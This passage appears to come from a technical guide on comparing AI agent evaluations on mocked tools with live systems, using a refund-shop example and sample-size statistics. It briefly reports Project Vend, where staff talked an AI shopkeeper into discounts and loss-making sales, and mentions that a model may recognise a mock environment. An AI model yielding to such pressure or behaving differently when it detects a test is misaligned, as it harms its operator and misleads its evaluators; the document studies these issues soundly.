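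The choice of grader also affected the results. A more lenient judge accepted 7.5% to 10.4% of the browser runs that failed the strict check, although it ranked the four versions in the same order. If a tester uses the lenient judge for the simulation and the strict check for the browser, some of the apparent transfer gap will come from the difference between the graders.

*EXP-002*, a small test published on a personal blog, shows how averages can conceal disagreement. An agent that manages a home collection of films and television programmes averaged 3.57 out of 5 on 14 tasks with mocked tools and 3.77 over three rounds with the real ones. The author concludes that mock scores are a conservative lower bound and that tasks kept their order of difficulty.

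The blog's figures support neither conclusion. It lists scores for eight of the tasks, and all eight scored higher with the real tools, by about 1.4 points on average. If the overall averages cover all 14 tasks, the other six must have averaged about 1.4 points lower with the real tools. The tasks also ranked differently. The two listed tasks with the lowest mock scores (1.67 and 2.00) had some of the highest scores with the real tools (4.33 and 4.50). One model and 14 tasks are weak evidence about mocks in general, but these differences are a good reason to compare results task by task.

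For agents that use tools through MCP, researchers have mostly compared the responses of substitute and live tools, as Wang and colleagues did in *MCP-Persona*, rather than agents' success rates. Guo and colleagues came closer with MirrorAPI, whose trained simulator gave three agents success rates similar to those with real services. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) draws its tasks from runs on live MCP servers but scores agents on replayed tool responses, because live tools change.

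Such changes also make the live result harder to measure. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that a program can't easily verify that an agent has finished its task when websites keep changing, and that it is unclear whether published scores on one live-web benchmark are stable from run to run. A study can therefore find a transfer gap even when the substitute is sound, because the live measurement is unreliable.

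None of these studies compared how often agents misbehave on their own initiative on substitutes and on live systems. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's comparison of forecast and measured rates of misbehaviour, which mostly concerned chat.

### What robot trials add

Robotics has more comparisons of this kind, because robots have to work outside simulation. The results vary widely. *DREAM* (2026) tested three control programs on two tasks, in simulation and on a real robot. Success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation, except in one case where they were equal. The simulation still ranked the programs correctly on both tasks, but a random ranking of three programs would have a one in six chance of being correct on each task.

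*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, based on 752 real tasks. In *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), the rank correlation across nine models was only 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure. Results carried over better for simple tasks with some room for error, such as stacking bowls, than for tasks that needed precise alignment.

The figures don't apply to software agents, which don't have to grip anything, but how well a substitute predicts live results probably depends on the task for them too. If the shop has shown that its mock predicts live results for looking up orders, it still doesn't know whether the mock predicts what happens when a payment times out.

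### Three looser comparisons

Some comparisons change the tasks along with the setting. *ClawBench* (2026), which is unrelated to ClawsBench, tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites and intercepted the final request of each task. It reports that models with strong scores on earlier web benchmarks did not score as well on these tasks. The tasks may simply be harder, though, because they were chosen to involve entering information and changing records.

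Vending-Bench, a simulated business, and Project Vend, a real shop, differ in more ways. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business roles, published Vending-Bench in 2025. In the simulation, an agent orders stock and sets prices for a vending machine, and formulas determine how much customers buy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, although every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

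The simulated customers could not haggle, so the simulation could not reveal this weakness. The model, goods and tools also differed between the simulation and the real shop, and the shop was a single run with customers who enjoyed testing its limits, so comparing the two can't quantify the transfer gap. The comparison can still show testers what to add to the simulation, in this case customers who ask for a discount.

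The third comparison kept the agents' work the same and changed only the grader. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether an agent's code change fixes each one. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the problems. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted the rest as failures.

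The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and approved only 68%, although their projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points lower without it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

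Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's changes had much worse code quality than the Anthropic models' changes, so the gap may differ between models, which can change how they rank.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study does show that a large gap can arise even in a perfectly realistic environment. For example, a payment ledger with the right €60 refund might pass the shop's automatic grader but still be unacceptable to its accountant.

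### Checking a mock with a few live runs

The shop can measure its own gap by running some of the same tasks on both the mock and the live service. It then corrects the average from its many mock runs:

corrected estimate = mean over all mock runs + mean paired difference (live minus mock).

Suppose the agent succeeds in 82% of 2,000 mock runs, each on a different refund case. Staff then place 100 real orders of the same kinds, copy each one into the mock, and run the agent once on the live system and once on the mock. The results of these 100 pairs are as follows.

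| | Succeeds live | Fails live |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the mock | 67 | 13 |
| Fails on the mock | 4 | 16 |

On these 100 tasks the agent scores 80% on the mock and 71% live, so the mean paired difference is (4 − 13)/100, or −9 points. The corrected estimate is 82 − 9 = 73%.

To find its uncertainty, the tester needs the variance of the paired differences. Each difference is 1 if the agent succeeds only live, −1 if it succeeds only on the mock, and 0 otherwise. The average of their squares is 17/100, so the variance is 0.17 − 0.09² ≈ 0.162. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

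√(0.82 × 0.18/2000 + 0.162/100) ≈ 0.041.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, or 65% to 81%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs, so another 10,000 mock runs would hardly narrow the interval.

The 100 live runs alone give 71%, plus or minus 9 points. The 2,000 mock runs therefore improve the estimate about as much as 22 more live runs would. How much they help depends on how often the agent gets the same result on a task in both settings. The next table varies only this overlap and keeps the paired scores at 80% and 71%.

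| Overlap between mock and live results | Succeeds on both | Only on the mock | Only live | Fails on both | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As close as possible | 71 | 9 | 0 | 20 | 73% ± 6 |
| The example above | 67 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 73% ± 8 |
| No better than chance | 57 | 23 | 14 | 6 | 73% ± 12 |

With chance overlap, the corrected estimate is less precise than the live runs alone. If the mock runs are plentiful and r is the correlation between mock and live results on the same tasks, the correction helps only when

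r > σ_M / (2σ_L),

where σ_M and σ_L are the standard deviations of the mock and live results. For two success rates of similar size, the threshold is about 0.5. In the example r is 0.56 and the threshold is 0.44, which explains the small gain.

Robotics researchers have found the same limit in practice. SureSim, a method described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), combines many simulated runs with a few paired real ones. When the simulated results predicted the real ones poorly, adding more simulated runs made the estimate no more precise than one based on real runs alone.

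A tester can avoid making the estimate worse by giving the mock less weight:

estimate = live mean + w × (mean over all mock runs − mock mean on the paired tasks).

With w = 1 this is the corrected estimate, and with w = 0 it uses only the live runs. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 72%, plus or minus 7 points. If the tester chooses w from the same 100 pairs, the interval will be slightly too narrow.

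The 17 tasks with different results deserve more attention than the average. If most of the 13 tasks that succeeded only on the mock involve requests that the real service rejects for a missing field, the programmer can fix the mock. The tester then needs new pairs to measure the remaining gap, because the mock will match the real service more closely on the tasks used to fix it than on others. The 16 tasks that failed in both settings also need checking, because they may have failed for different reasons in each.

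Results on a mock and a live system would sometimes disagree even if the mock were perfect. An agent with a 75% chance of success on a task will get different results in two runs on the same system 37.5% of the time. In *EXP-002*, real tools returned the same response in all three rounds of one task, but the scores were 4.33, 1.83 and 4.17 because the agent skipped a step in the second round. Repeating some tasks on the mock shows how much of the disagreement comes from variation in the agent.

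The correction also applies only to the kinds of case in the live sample. If the shop leaves refunds above €100 out of the live runs for safety, it has no evidence about the gap for those refunds. If staff play the customers, the pairs measure differences between the payment services but not between staff and real customers. To choose between two agents, the shop should run both on the same live tasks, since a gap measured for one may not hold for the other.

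### When a failure never appears

Paired runs are poor at finding rare faults. If the live service causes a double payment once in 1,000 runs and the mock never does, there is a 90% chance that 100 pairs will show no difference at all. The tester can still calculate how common an unseen failure might be. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

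p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate after 300 clean runs. After 50 clean live payments, the limit is about 6%. The shop would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000.

The limit on the failure rate assumes that the runs are independent. If the shop repeats 30 refund cases ten times each, and the details of a case largely determine whether the agent fails, it has closer to 30 independent runs than 300, and the limit may be nearer 10%. If the grader catches only half of the double payments, the true rate could be about 2% even with none recorded in 300 independent runs.

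The limit also applies only to the conditions tested, so even 30,000 clean mock runs don't tighten the limit from 50 live payments. A shop can combine mock and live runs only if it has good evidence that the failure is equally likely in both.

### When to check again

A transfer gap is specific to one model, harness and service, and it can change when any of them does. A new model may use a search method that the mock lacks, or retry failed payments in a way that exposes a fault in the mock's ledger. It may also recognise the mock more easily than the old model did. The shop should run new pairs of mock and live runs when it changes the model, because the old live runs show only what the old agent did.

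Benchmark results can depend on whether a model is reached through an API or a chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to seven chat products and to the closest matching models available through APIs. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs, and the ranking of the systems could also differ. For ChatGPT, the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Adding publicly circulated copies of the products' system prompts or changing the available settings didn't reliably remove the difference.

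These were chatbots answering questions, and some of the gap may come from comparing different model versions, because the companies don't reveal exactly which version serves each response. But agents' scores also depend heavily on the harness, so the shop should check again after changing the refund rules in the system prompt, the tool definitions, the memory or how the harness handles timeouts. It probably doesn't need to make more live payments after correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's closing message.

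Services also change, so *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on successive versions of MCP servers. The shop can repeat its harmless comparison of the mock's responses with the payment provider's whenever the provider announces an update, and on a regular schedule to catch unannounced changes. The programmer should correct any differences before anyone pays for paired runs.

A repeat check can be smaller, but then it will detect only large changes. With 30 pairs and the same amount of disagreement as in the example, the 95% interval for the gap is about 14 points either way. A check of that size can detect that a new login procedure has broken most refunds, but not whether the gap has grown from 9 points to 15.
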